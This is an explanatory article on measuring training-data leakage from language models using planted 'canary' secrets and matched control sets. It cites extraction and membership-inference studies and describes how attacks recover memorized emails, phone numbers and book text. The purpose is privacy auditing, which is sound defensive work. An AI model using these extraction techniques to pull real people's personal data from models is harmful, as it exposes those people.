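# Simulated secrets as ground truth for testing privacy attacks on machine-learning models

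## Privacy attacks and why their recall is hard to measure

A privacy attack on a machine-learning model is an attempt to learn about the model's training data by studying the model alone. Language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word, are trained on web pages, emails, court records and medical notes. They sometimes reproduce parts of this material, including names, addresses and phone numbers. In a privacy audit, developers or researchers run these attacks themselves to measure how much a model leaks.

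Suppose an attack makes a model print 100 phone numbers, and the tester establishes that 40 of them were in the training data. The attack's precision, the share of its output that is correct, is 40%. Its recall is the share of all the phone numbers in the training data that it recovered, which the tester can't calculate without knowing how many there were. The same output would mean a recall of 80% if the training data held 50 phone numbers, but 0.1% if it held 40,000.

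Precision is enough for some purposes. A thief who wants a few working phone numbers cares mostly about how many of the printed numbers work. But a hospital deciding whether to release a model, or a researcher checking whether a defence has helped, needs to know recall. Measuring recall requires a complete list of the right answers (the ground truth), which real training data seldom comes with. Testers therefore plant artificial records, called canaries, containing secrets they chose, so they know exactly what there is to find.

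### Training, memorization and the main attacks

A language model consists of millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs text through the model one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, compares the model's prediction with the token that followed, and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable next time. Pre-training uses a very large, general collection of text, usually from the web. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, specialised set, such as one firm's emails or one clinic's notes, and confidential text often enters at this stage.

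At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The product of these probabilities along a text is the probability that the model gives to the whole text. Because the product shrinks quickly with length, researchers work with the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability, usually averaged over the tokens. Perplexity expresses the same average on another scale:

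perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log Pr(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the text. A model that gave every token of a text a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10 on it. A perplexity close to 1 means that the model predicted nearly every token with confidence. On a common proverb that is unremarkable. On a string of random digits it is a strong sign that the model has met the string before, since no general knowledge of language helps to predict it.

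People often confuse this sort of memorization with overfitting. A model overfits when it predicts its training data markedly better, on average, than new text from the same source, whereas memorization concerns single records. A model may recite one of its million training records word for word and predict the rest no better than new text, and its average loss will hardly change. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed this with OpenAI's language model GPT-2. After about twelve passes over 40 gigabytes of web text, GPT-2's loss on that text was only about 10% lower than on unseen text, so it did not overfit by the usual standard. The researchers still extracted hundreds of exact passages from it, some of which had appeared in only one training document.

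They carried out an extraction attack, which makes a model produce text from its training data. The term covers tests of quite different difficulty. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) call a passage discoverably memorized if the model reproduces the rest of it exactly when given its true beginning. They call it extractably memorized if an attacker who has never seen the training data can find a prompt that produces it. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker already has part of a record, such as a court report with one name blacked out, and tries to fill in the gap.

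Membership inference is a more modest attack that only guesses whether a given record was in the training data. In its simplest version, the attacker computes the model's loss on the record and answers "yes" if the loss is below some threshold. If the attack says "yes" to 300 of 1,000 records from the training data and 10 of 1,000 records from outside it, its true positive rate, also called recall, is 30% and its false positive rate is 1%. A higher threshold raises both rates, so testers often summarise the trade-off with the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. To calculate any of these figures, testers must know for certain which records were in the training data.

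Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about a training procedure. For any two datasets that differ in a single record, the probability of any given outcome from training on one dataset is at most e^ε times its probability from training on the other, plus a small allowance δ. A small ε means no single record can change the trained model much, though a fact that appears in many records may still leak.

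### Matching output against a known corpus

The most direct ground truth is the training data itself, which a few developers publish. The open models GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia were all trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 383 billion tokens. The Pile includes the Enron emails, roughly half a million messages that a US energy regulator put into the public domain after investigating the Enron Corporation. These emails contain real people's contact details.

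In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to the opening example on the Enron emails. They listed the 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that occur in both the original Enron collection and the Pile's copy of it. Then they sent 5,000 prompts to a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters, and repeated the run three times. An average run produced 939 distinct strings formatted as phone numbers, of which 15 were on the list. Precision was 1.6% and, because the length of the list is known, recall can be calculated as a little under 0.06%. When they pooled 63 runs over seven models and three prompt styles, 4.0% of the listed phone numbers appeared at least once.

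Even this key covers only the Enron part of the Pile, so a real phone number that the model learned from another web page counts as an invention, and the true precision is probably higher than 1.6%. Email addresses can cause the opposite error, because a model that has learned the pattern of a first name, a full stop, a surname and the company's domain can compose a correct address without having memorized it. Makhlouf and colleagues count such an address as a leak, which is reasonable because the model still reveals a real person's address, but it is weaker evidence of memorization.

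Even with a complete key, a model has no single recall figure. In *PII-Scope*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, to recover the email addresses of 308 people in the Enron emails. They recovered 1% of the addresses when the prompt was the last five tokens before the address in the real email, and about 21% when it was 150 tokens of true context. When the prompt was a stock sentence containing only the person's name, they recovered between 0.3% and 3.9%, depending on the sentence. The model, people and addresses were the same throughout, so a recall figure means little without a statement of what the attacker knew.

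Nasr and colleagues found, on the same model, that two extraction methods also miss different sequences. Of 16,647 sequences from the Pile, prompting with the true beginning extracted 5,010. Letting the model generate several hundred billion tokens from random Wikipedia snippets extracted 2,417, and only 1,799 sequences appeared in both sets. More than 600 sequences therefore came out under random prompting although the supposedly easier test had marked them as not memorized. The training data is a complete record of what the model saw, but it does not show what the model could be made to print, and each measured recall applies only to the attack used.

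For membership inference, and for any check on false alarms, the tester also needs text that the model certainly did not see, which is hard to find. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), for example, compares Enron emails with a control set from a 2007 collection of emails made for spam research. Many of the legitimate messages in that collection were news digests with whole articles copied in, and those articles had very likely reached the training data through the web. The experimenters had to filter out these digests before they could use the remaining 2,000 emails as a control.

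The larger difficulty is that suitable data is scarce. According to Makhlouf and colleagues, the Enron emails are the only public corpus that is both part of a known training set and rich in real personal data. Findings from one American company's office emails may not hold for medical notes or chat logs, and the developers of the leading commercial models do not publish their training data.

### Tagging personal data automatically

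A tester who holds a private dataset can try to build the answer key automatically with a named-entity recogniser, a tool that marks everything in the text that looks like a name, an address or a date. The marked items become the list of secrets.

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, built the best-known measurement of this type. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on three collections: cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the Enron emails, and online reviews of healthcare facilities. They then generated about four million tokens from each model, ran the tagger over the output, and compared the tagged items with those in the training data. If C is the set of items the tagger found in the training data and C̃ the set the attack produced, then

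recall = |C ∩ C̃| / |C|  and  precision = |C ∩ C̃| / |C̃|.

To avoid attributing names the model already knew to the fine-tuning data, the researchers first generated 13 million tokens from the original public model and excluded any names that appeared there. On the court cases, the attack had a recall of 23% and a precision of 30% against the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and a recall of 9% against the smallest version. Training with differential privacy at ε = 8 reduced both recall and precision to about 3%. Further sampling raised recall but lowered precision, which was 50% after the first half-million tokens and had fallen to 30% by the time recall reached 23%.

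All of this depends on C, which consists of whatever the tagger marked. Lukas and colleagues cite tests on a hand-annotated portion of the same court cases, in which a tagger trained on the annotations found 84 to 93% of the personal data and one without that training found 77%. If the training data holds 1,000 secrets and the tagger lists 770 of them, an attack that recovers 177 of the listed secrets has a measured recall of 23%. It may also have recovered anywhere from none to all of the 230 unlisted secrets, so its true recall is between 18% and 41%. False entries in the list distort the figure too, since an attack cannot recover a secret that was never there. Lukas and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on leakage. That is right for the number of leaked items, but the measured share can be too high or too low because the tagger's mistakes also affect the denominator.

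The problem is worse when the same tagger also serves as the defence. Lukas and colleagues trained some of their models on scrubbed text, where blanks replaced the personal data that the tagger had found, and measured an extraction recall of 0%. But any name the tagger missed during scrubbing stayed in the training data, and the tagger would probably miss it again if the model printed it. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge that one tagger did both jobs. The 0% recall therefore shows that scrubbing removes the personal data the tagger can detect, but gives little information about the data it misses.

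Simpler detectors, which search for strings of a certain format, do badly on phone numbers. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) ran a set of search patterns and filtering rules over the whole Pile and got 1,275,862 hits for phone numbers. After checking a random sample by hand, they estimated that only about 278,000 of these, or 22%, were phone numbers. One false hit was "MAXINT=2147483647", a programming constant that begins with a Dallas area code. The hand check measured only precision. To find out how many phone numbers the detector had missed, people would have had to read ordinary documents in bulk, which takes many annotators and would expose the personal data to all of them. There is therefore no figure for the total number of phone numbers in the Pile, even though it is one of the most closely studied training sets.

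With newer detectors, the problem shifts to the training labels. According to OpenAI's model card (2026) for Privacy Filter, a small model that detects personal data, a model of the GPT-5 family supplied labels where public training texts lacked correct ones. These labels may well be good, but a detector trained on them will still tend to miss what the labelling model misses, so agreement between the two doesn't prove that either is right.

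People can annotate text by hand. The notable example is the set of annotated court cases, but it contains only 1,268 of an estimated 11,500 cases. Lukas and colleagues could not fine-tune a model on so few cases and get both a reasonable privacy guarantee and usable predictions.

### Records whose secrets are gone

Leakage matters most for text like medical notes. Institutions normally de-identify these notes before sharing them for research, by removing names, dates, addresses and record numbers or replacing them with placeholders. This protects the patients, but it also removes the information an extraction test would look for. A model trained on "[NAME] was admitted on [DATE]" cannot reveal the name. The hospital may keep the original notes, but an outside tester does not have them.

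De-identification itself relies on a tagger, which misses some secrets. Lukas and colleagues cite recall on clinical text of 97% for names and 80% for care unit numbers. At 97% recall, about 300 of every 10,000 name mentions would remain. A model can memorize these real secrets, but they cannot serve as an answer key because nobody has a list of them. If someone did, the secrets would already have been removed. To get around this, some researchers replace the removed names with invented ones, which makes the notes a form of planted data.

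### Searching the web for what a closed model prints

When the training data is secret, a tester can check whether a model's output appears anywhere else. Carlini and colleagues did this by hand in 2020, because OpenAI had released GPT-2 but not the web pages it was trained on. They generated 600,000 samples, ranked them by several measures of suspiciously high probability, and selected 1,800 to inspect. One of four authors then searched for each sample on Google and marked it as memorized if a substantial piece matched a page exactly. OpenAI later checked the samples against the original data. In total, 604 of the 1,800 were memorized, a precision of 33.5%. The best combination of methods reached 67%. The memorized passages included the contact details of 16 private individuals.

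This proved that models leak, but it gave only a lower bound on how much. The researchers inspected 0.3% of the text they had generated, and Nasr and colleagues later estimated the verified memorized text at about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. Web search also becomes less reliable for checking outputs as pages disappear. Some of the memorized pages had already gone from the web and survived only in Google's cache, so someone searching later would have concluded that the model had made the text up. The model also produced working web addresses whose source nobody could find, and the researchers did not count these.

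Three years later, Nasr and colleagues automated the search. They combined four public training collections, including the Pile, into a nine-terabyte reference set, and counted as memorized any 50-token stretch of output that appeared in it verbatim. With 200 dollars' worth of queries to the model then behind ChatGPT, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages. To test the reference set, they also searched the web by hand for 494 outputs. They found 150 of them online, but only 70 in the reference set. The automated search had therefore missed more than half of what the manual search found, and the manual search was itself limited by gaps in the search engine's coverage.

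They also tried to estimate the total that better attacks might extract. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking N fish, later catching K more, and counting the L that carry a mark. The estimate is N·K/L. Applied to memorized passages, this formula gives a total that is much too low, because it assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, while a model outputs some passages far more readily than others. Good–Turing estimation, which uses the frequencies seen so far to predict how often the next find will be new, works better but needs a great deal of data. On ChatGPT, where 93% of the memorized passages had turned up only once, it gave a minimum of 1.5 million passages, a figure they advised against relying on. Based on a comparison with an open model, they thought the total was more likely to be in the hundreds of millions, at least a hundred times higher.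 Both estimates cover only passages in the reference set, and neither measures how many personal secrets the training data held.

In the same study, the researchers took the 1,000 longest memorized passages that ChatGPT had already output, supplied everything except the last 50 tokens, and asked for the ending. The chat model completed 3.5% of them exactly, while a sibling model without the chat training completed 75%. An auditor who had used only this standard test on the chat model would have reported very little memorization, even though the model's earlier output showed that it had memorized these passages.

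More recent work on closed models measures recall properly by choosing a different target. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models on well-known books in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order, and divided the total by the book's known length, which gives a true fraction. For the first Harry Potter novel, the best run on each model recovered 95.8% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The runs used different settings, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. For most of the other books, the runs recovered 10% of the text or less.

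The method depends on two things that personal data lacks. First, a tester can buy the book, whereas nobody outside the developer knows which people's details went into the training set. Second, a 100-word match is so unlikely by chance that it proves the text was in the training data. A ten-digit match is much weaker evidence, because a model that has learned which area codes exist can produce someone's actual phone number by luck.

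### What a test with planted secrets may claim

Planting secrets gives the tester a complete list of what an attack should find, which real data lacks. But results for invented records may not tell us much about real ones. How much this matters depends on whether the tester wants to show that one attack or defence works better than another, establish how much leakage is possible in the worst case, or estimate the risk to real records.

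If a tester trains one model with a defence and one without, plants the same secrets in both and attacks them in the same way, the test may rank the two models correctly even when the number of secrets recovered is far from the real one. The ranking goes wrong when one of the methods being compared treats planted secrets differently from real ones. For example, a scrubbing tool that looks for names and phone numbers will miss a planted string of random letters, so scrubbing will appear worthless. The same tool will delete a planted "John Smith" nearly every time, so scrubbing will appear almost perfect. The ranking can also depend on the score used. In Lukas and colleagues' tests on court cases, scrubbing did better than differential privacy on extraction (0% recall against 3%) but worse on membership inference (an AUC of 0.82 against 0.5, where lower is better for privacy).

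To support a claim about the worst case, planted secrets must be at least as easy to recover as the most exposed real record. Otherwise the test understates the worst case. The secrets need not resemble real data, and one unlike anything else in the training set may work better. A successful attack proves that the training procedure can leak at least that much, but a failed attack may just be weak, as the 3.5% on ChatGPT illustrates. Upper limits on leakage have to come from proofs, such as those of differential privacy, and Carlini and colleagues recommend audits as a complement to them.

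Estimating the risk to real records is the most demanding of the three, because the planted secrets must match the real ones in everything that affects leakage. The kind of secret makes a large difference. Subramani and colleagues found that the largest Pythia model they tested completed about 20% of a sample of real email addresses exactly, but only 3% of ordinary phone numbers. Carlini and colleagues doubted in 2020 whether canaries inserted into a finished dataset represent natural data, and *SynthTextEval* (2025), a toolkit for evaluating machine-generated text, describes canary tests as controlled but "not always reflective of actual PII [personally identifiable information] leakage". How often a secret occurs matters at least as much as what kind it is. Over all their runs, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 1.4% of the phone numbers that occurred once in the training data and 27% of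 the email addresses that occurred fifty times or more, as an address in an email signature easily does. A tester who used single planted phone numbers to estimate the risk to such addresses would underestimate it by a factor of almost twenty.

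## Planting secrets and keeping a matched control set

A canary test is a randomised experiment on a training run. The tester writes a set of canaries, randomly picks some to add to the training data, trains the model, and checks whether an attack does better on the planted canaries than on the held-out ones. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced these planted records and named them after the canary in the coal mine.

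### The procedure step by step

The tester starts with a format, a fixed text with blanks, such as "The random number is" followed by nine blanks. An attack must pick the secret out of a billion candidates if the blanks hold nine digits, but only 10,000 if they hold a four-digit code. Carlini and colleagues found that the wording of the fixed text made little difference in their tests, but Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) later found in *Unmasking the Secret Code* that the text around a secret can matter a great deal.

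A random number generator then fills the blanks. Since every value was equally likely beforehand, a model that ranks the right one first among a billion almost certainly got it from the training data. Richer formats need more care because one detail can reveal another. For *Hubble*, a suite of language models built to study memorization, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted biographies with nine attributes each and chose names to suit each person's nationality, to make the biographies plausible. An attacker can often guess the nationality from such a name, so a correct answer proves little until the tester knows how often the attack succeeds on people who were not in the training data.

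Next, the tester randomly assigns each canary to be planted or held out. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, generated 6,000 canaries, randomly chose 3,000 to plant, and held out the other 3,000. The tester can also use more than two groups. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data, and the texts with zero copies served as the control for the others.

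Testers either add canaries to the training data as extra records or swap them for existing ones. Swapping keeps training the same length but removes more real data with each repetition. Mitchell and colleagues planted each of their 3,000 canaries ten times, replacing 6.4% of their training emails. They chose that share to get clear statistics and would expect it to be lower in production. In one experiment by Schwarzschild and colleagues, canaries made up 46% of the training examples at the highest repetition count, so the model was no longer learning quite the same task.

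Planting secrets disturbs pre-training much less because the data is so large. The 818,000 insertions by Wei and colleagues made up 0.08% of the tokens in their smaller corpus, and the resulting models did no worse on general tests. They inserted each text between two existing documents, with the usual end-of-document markers around it. Ordinary documents are sometimes split across two training sequences, but they kept each planted text whole, which may make it slightly easier to memorize.

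Training must then use exactly the same architecture, number of steps and settings as the final model, because these can change how strongly a model memorizes. Carlini and colleagues planted a canary five times in 500 megabytes of Wikipedia text and trained many models with different settings. Models that predicted new text about equally well differed enormously in how strongly they had memorized the canary. The model that predicted best had memorized it well enough for an attacker to extract it.

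Finally, the tester attacks both sets. Mitchell and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each canary, had it generate the next ten, and subtracted the number of successes on held-out canaries from the number on planted ones. Suppose an attack completes 400 of 3,000 planted canaries and 25 of 3,000 held-out ones. Its recall is 13.3%, but it would have completed about 0.8% anyway from general patterns in language, so training on the planted canaries accounts for roughly 12.5 percentage points.

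### Why the assignment must be random

How well an attack does on a canary depends on many things, such as whether a name is common, a digit string has a pattern, or a sentence is easy to predict. Random assignment balances these traits across the planted and control sets, apart from chance differences. The same model then scores both sets. If the attack does clearly better on the planted canaries, the only remaining explanation is that they were in the training data.

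Canary i would get a score sᵢ(1) if planted and sᵢ(0) if held out. The tester observes only one of the two, but the average score of the planted set minus the average score of the held-out set is an unbiased estimate of the average of sᵢ(1) − sᵢ(0). This estimate gets more precise as the sets grow. If an attack completes about 1% of canaries regardless of training, the difference between two sets of 3,000 will typically be off by about a quarter of a percentage point. With 30 in each set, it will typically be off by about 2.6 points, which is larger than the 1% rate.

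Testers can reduce the noise further by comparing each canary with itself. Mitchell and colleagues score a canary c as

s(c) = log Pr(c | fine-tuned model) − log Pr(c | pretrained model),

so that a canary made of common words gets no credit for having been likely from the start. The held-out set is still necessary, because fine-tuning on emails makes every email-like text more probable, including those the model was not trained on.

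This separation is seldom possible with natural records. A sentence that occurs 200 times in a web corpus is likely to be a licence notice or a slogan, and a model may reproduce it because it is repeated or because it is simple. Wei and colleagues give this as a reason for assigning repetition counts at random, so that a text with 256 copies in their data is on average no simpler than one with a single copy.

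### The first planted secrets

*The Secret Sharer* opens with a demonstration in which Carlini and colleagues added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to the Penn Treebank, about five megabytes of financial news text. They then trained a small model, with about 600,000 parameters, to predict the combined text one character at a time, and stopped before it began to overfit. When they prompted the model with the sentence up to "078-", it completed the number.

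They then repeated the experiment with a random number, in the sentence "The random number is 281265017", and computed the probability of every possible nine-digit ending. The planted number was the most probable. The next most probable differed from it by a single digit and was about 15 times less probable. Any of the other numbers could have been planted instead, so together they form a very large held-out set. However, a user who typed the beginning of the sentence and always accepted the most likely next digit would not have found the secret, because the most likely first digit was 0 rather than 2. Their search algorithm, which explores the most probable endings first, found a planted nine-digit number after about 100,000 queries.

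For larger systems they reported exposure, which rises by one bit each time the canary's rank among the candidate secrets halves. A canary left out of the training data typically has an exposure of 1. In an English–Vietnamese translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, planting a social security number once made it about 1,000 times more likely than chance. When the number was planted four times, the model memorized it fully and ranked no other number above it.

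The largest test was on Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email, whose model was trained on the emails of millions of users. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries of five or seven random words. They assumed the attacker knew the first two and last two words, and the words in between were the secret. They planted different canaries between one and 10,000 times among more than a billion training sequences. The model showed no measurable memorization of the rarest canaries. Even at 10,000 copies, exposure reached only 10, which again means about 1,000 times likelier than chance and was far too low for extraction. In both systems, a canary that made up roughly one training example in 100,000 had the same effect, but the models are so different that this may be a coincidence.

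The same kind of test can compare defences. A single canary inserted into the Penn Treebank had an exposure of 31 after ordinary training, high enough to extract it. In every model trained with differential privacy, its exposure was below 4, even when ε was a billion, a value at which the formal guarantee provides practically no protection. To check whether models memorize only artificial insertions, Carlini and colleagues trained separate models on the mail of individual Enron employees who had sent real credit card or social security numbers, and extracted three of those numbers. This shows that memorization is not limited to planted secrets, but three extractions are too few to establish whether real and planted secrets leak at the same rate.

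### When the secret is already on the web

The number in the opening demonstration was the real Social Security number of Hilda Schrader Whitcher, an executive's secretary at a wallet manufacturer in Lockport, New York. According to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Cards Issued by Woolworth*, the company printed it on a sample card that it put in its wallets in 1938, and many buyers used the number as their own. In 1943, the peak year, 5,755 people were using it. In total, over 40,000 people reported it as theirs. The agency eventually voided it.

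This makes the number harmless to publish, and using it did not compromise the test, because the model started from random parameters and was trained only on the Penn Treebank and the added sentence. Everything it could reproduce came from that sentence and the Treebank's five megabytes of financial news. Repeating the test with a random number gave the same result.

Planting 078-05-1120 would be a worthless test on a model pretrained on web text, because the number is already online. The Social Security Administration's history prints it in full, as do Consumerist's *Social Security Numbers Decoded* (2007) and Gizmodo's *The most abused Social Security number of all time is 078-05-1120*. The model may complete the number before the tester plants it, and the tester would then wrongly conclude that the model learned it during fine-tuning. Random held-out numbers would not reveal the mistake,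 because they aren't famous, and the gap between them and the planted number would look like memorization from fine-tuning. The tester can catch the problem by running the attack on the pretrained model first. Other specimen numbers carry the same risk. The agency mentions more than a dozen similar cases, including 219-09-9999, a made-up number it printed on a pamphlet in 1940.

Fresh random secrets avoid most of this. Every four-digit code appears many times on the web, but the link between a code and an invented person exists only in the planted record. Schwarzschild and colleagues create such links by adding a made-up customer name and a four-digit request number to ordinary banking queries. Once someone publishes a canary, it may end up in web training data, so tests of later web-trained models need new canaries.

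For longer texts, testers need to search the corpus for matches. Before training, Wei and colleagues removed 7,540 documents that matched their planted texts, less than 0.002% of the corpus, and dropped short texts that produced many accidental matches. They also took some passages from Wikipedia articles about events after the corpus's cutoff date. Only someone with access to the pre-training corpus can clean it this way. A tester who fine-tunes another developer's model has to rely on fresh secrets and on comparing the model with its version before fine-tuning.

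### Control sets collected after training

Researchers cannot plant anything in a finished commercial model, so many have assembled the two sets afterwards. They use older material that the developer very probably trained on, such as Wikipedia articles or well-known books, as members (texts from the training data). The non-members come from the same sources but appeared after the training data ended.

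In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a type of survey paper), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested whether such sets are comparable. They trained a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in each text and ignores their order, to tell members from non-members. The classifier never uses the language model under attack, so it cannot detect memorization. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. On properly matched sets, the classifier should get an AUC of about 0.5.

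| Texts to classify | AUC reported for an attack on a language model | AUC from word counts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia excerpts (WikiMIA) | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Copyrighted books (BookMIA) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Project Gutenberg books | 0.86 | at least 0.97 |
| Academic papers | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The clues were often trivial. In the Wikipedia excerpts, the most useful words were years such as 2014 and 2023. The Gutenberg set came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, who had chosen two groups of books first published in similar years between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the start and end of its files, so the classifier could recognize the newer uploads. After Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, the classifier still reached 0.89, partly because the newer uploads contained fewer old spellings such as "mediæval".

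After these results, the reported scores are no longer evidence that the attacks detected memorization, though the attacks may still have detected some. Meeus and colleagues found that the developers of at least ten new attacks had relied on sets of this type. When they ran a range of attacks against a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a random split of the Pile, every AUC was between 0.47 and 0.54.

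Random splits of web text also have a weakness. Web pages share text, so the model has partly seen many of the supposed non-members, which pulls scores towards 0.5. According to one count cited by Meeus and colleagues, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training data. Filtering out the overlapping texts can undo the benefit of the random split by making members and non-members differ systematically. After strict filtering of GitHub code, word counts alone separated members from non-members with an AUC of 0.86.

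Planted canaries avoid both problems, because the tester assigns them at random and can make them unlike anything else in the corpus. Meeus and colleagues tested this on CroissantLLM, an open model whose pre-training data contained machine-written canaries, with 500 planted and 500 held out. Word counts distinguished the two sets with an AUC of 0.54, within the margin of error of chance. The most successful attack, which compares the target model's loss with that of a second model, reached 0.54 for canaries planted ten times and 0.70 for those planted 1,000 times. The second model, Llama 2, had also written both sets of canaries. This may have given the attack an advantage over other attacks, but it cannot explain why planted canaries scored higher than held-out ones, since Llama 2 wrote both.

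### Machine-written text as a control

A language model can produce any amount of new text that was certainly not in an older model's training data, so it seems like an easy source of non-members. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, tried this on the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. They started with human-written members and non-members, then replaced each non-member with a machine-written continuation of its first 30 tokens and left the members unchanged.

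An attack based on the model's loss had an AUC of 0.66 when the non-members were human-written text from Wikipedia. The AUC fell to 0.20, well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, when the non-members were continuations written by Llama 3.1. In four out of five pairs, the attack gave the new machine-written text a higher membership score than the real training text. The AUC was 0.39 with text from GPT-3.5, and as low as 0.02 for one attack when GPT-Neo wrote the continuations itself.

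The drop occurs because loss-based attacks treat high probability as a sign of membership, and language models write by choosing probable words. Largely the same words are probable under different language models, so text written by one model resembles memorized text when another model scores it. One attack, which divides the loss by the text's size after zlib compression, improved instead. Its AUC on Wikipedia rose from 0.62 with human-written non-members to 0.96 with continuations by Llama 2. The target model and the members were the same in both tests, so this rise, like the other attacks' falls, came from the machine-written text, though Naseh and Mireshghallah regard the attack as more robust.

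The same mismatch could also exaggerate leakage. If a tester plants machine-written canaries and uses human-written emails as the control, a loss-based attack may seem to detect the canaries even when the model has memorized nothing. Machine-written canaries avoid this problem when the same generator writes both sets from the same instructions and the tester then randomly chooses which texts to plant, as in the test by Mitchell and colleagues.

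### One training run or many

In the most direct audit of differential privacy, the auditor trains many models, some with a given record and some without, and measures how well an attack tells the two groups apart. This isolates the effect of that record because nothing else changes. The method is practical for small models, and Meeus and colleagues cite work that trained up to 100 image classifiers. Repeatedly pre-training a large language model is too expensive.

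The alternative is to train one model with many canaries. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes a procedure in which the auditor includes each canary with probability one half, then guesses which ones were included and may skip the doubtful cases. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) gives a simple version in which the auditor guesses "in" for the canaries with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and skips the rest.

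Because fair coin tosses decide which canaries are included, the accuracy of an auditor's guesses can give a lower bound on ε. Before training, each canary has even odds of being included. If the training procedure satisfies differential privacy, its result can shift those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, ignoring the small allowance δ. A guess is then right with a probability of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1. An auditor who is right 90% of the time over a large number of canaries can conclude that ε is at least ln 9, or about 2.2, minus a margin for chance.

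The margin depends on treating the random choices correctly. *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (2023) criticises earlier audits that planted several distinct canaries in each model and treated the results as independent without a rigorous justification. Choosing the canaries at random makes valid confidence intervals possible. An audit that trains only one model may still prove a smaller ε than one that trains many, but it needs much less computation, which makes it practical for large models. Canaries also work for image generators. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) used pictures of random noise as canaries, and some reached the highest possible exposure after only two insertions.

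Canaries that share a training run can also influence one another. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with planted canaries. Canaries with four copies each had a median exposure of 3.4 when all the others in the run also had four copies, and 13.3, the maximum, when others had more. Wei and colleagues found hardly any interference in pre-training. A model whose training data included all their planted texts behaved like models whose data included only the copyright, privacy or benchmark texts. The two findings are compatible because the canaries in the first experiment shared one format and formed part of a small fine-tuning set, whereas Wei and colleagues compared averages over very different kinds of text, spread thinly through 100 billion tokens.

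The comparison with held-out canaries remains valid despite interference, because the same model scores both sets. If the planted canaries teach the model their common format, the held-out ones also become more probable, and the subtraction removes this shared increase. But the remaining difference is the effect of planting a canary among many others, which may be larger than the effect of a single record alone.

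### The released model or a twin

A developer can plant canaries in the model it will release or in a second one trained for the test. Carlini and colleagues described a separate test model with an identical setup. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the released model, because the audit then measures the model people will use and requires no extra training run. Their canaries contain nobody's real data, so leaking one harms no one's privacy. But the canaries take up room in the training data, and the released model may occasionally produce an invented person's address.

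Planting the canaries in a twin model keeps them out of the product, but the twin's results apply to the product only if both models are trained the same way. The differences that Carlini and colleagues found between equally accurate models show that settings with little effect on performance can greatly affect the test results.

Training a second model without the planted secrets provides another control. Wei and colleagues trained each of their main models in two versions, one on the plain corpus and one with the planted texts added. They can compare a planted text with held-out texts in the same model, and can also compare results for the same text between the two versions. Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained models without canaries, to check whether the canaries had harmed the model's performance on ordinary tasks. For fine-tuning, the second model may take only a few hours of computing.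 For a large pre-training run, it doubles the cost, so planting secrets in the released model is often the only realistic choice.

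## Turning recovered secrets into scores

Suppose a tester writes 400 canaries, each with an invented customer's name and a random four-digit code, then plants a random 200 of them in the training data and holds out the rest. For each canary, an attacker gives the trained model the text before the code and has it generate 100 answers. The attack succeeds on a canary if the right code is among the answers. It succeeds on 30 planted canaries and 2 held-out ones.

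The tester can turn these results into several scores. Some count the secrets that were recovered. Others measure how close the model came to revealing the rest, or how confidently an attacker could tell which customers were in the training data.

### Recall, chance level and lift

Recall is 30 out of 200, or 15%. The attack also recovers 2 of the 200 held-out canaries, or 1%. The model never saw these codes, so 1% is the chance level. The expected rate is also about 1%, because each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a random code, which gives 100 answers about a 1 in 100 chance of including a match.

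Subtracting the chance level from the recall gives a difference of 14 percentage points. Mitchell and colleagues report this difference as a number of canaries, which they call reconstruction lift. In the example, the lift is 30 − 2 = 28. A lift is hard to interpret without the size of the sets, because in their tests, with 3,000 canaries in each set, a lift of 28 would be less than 1% of a set.

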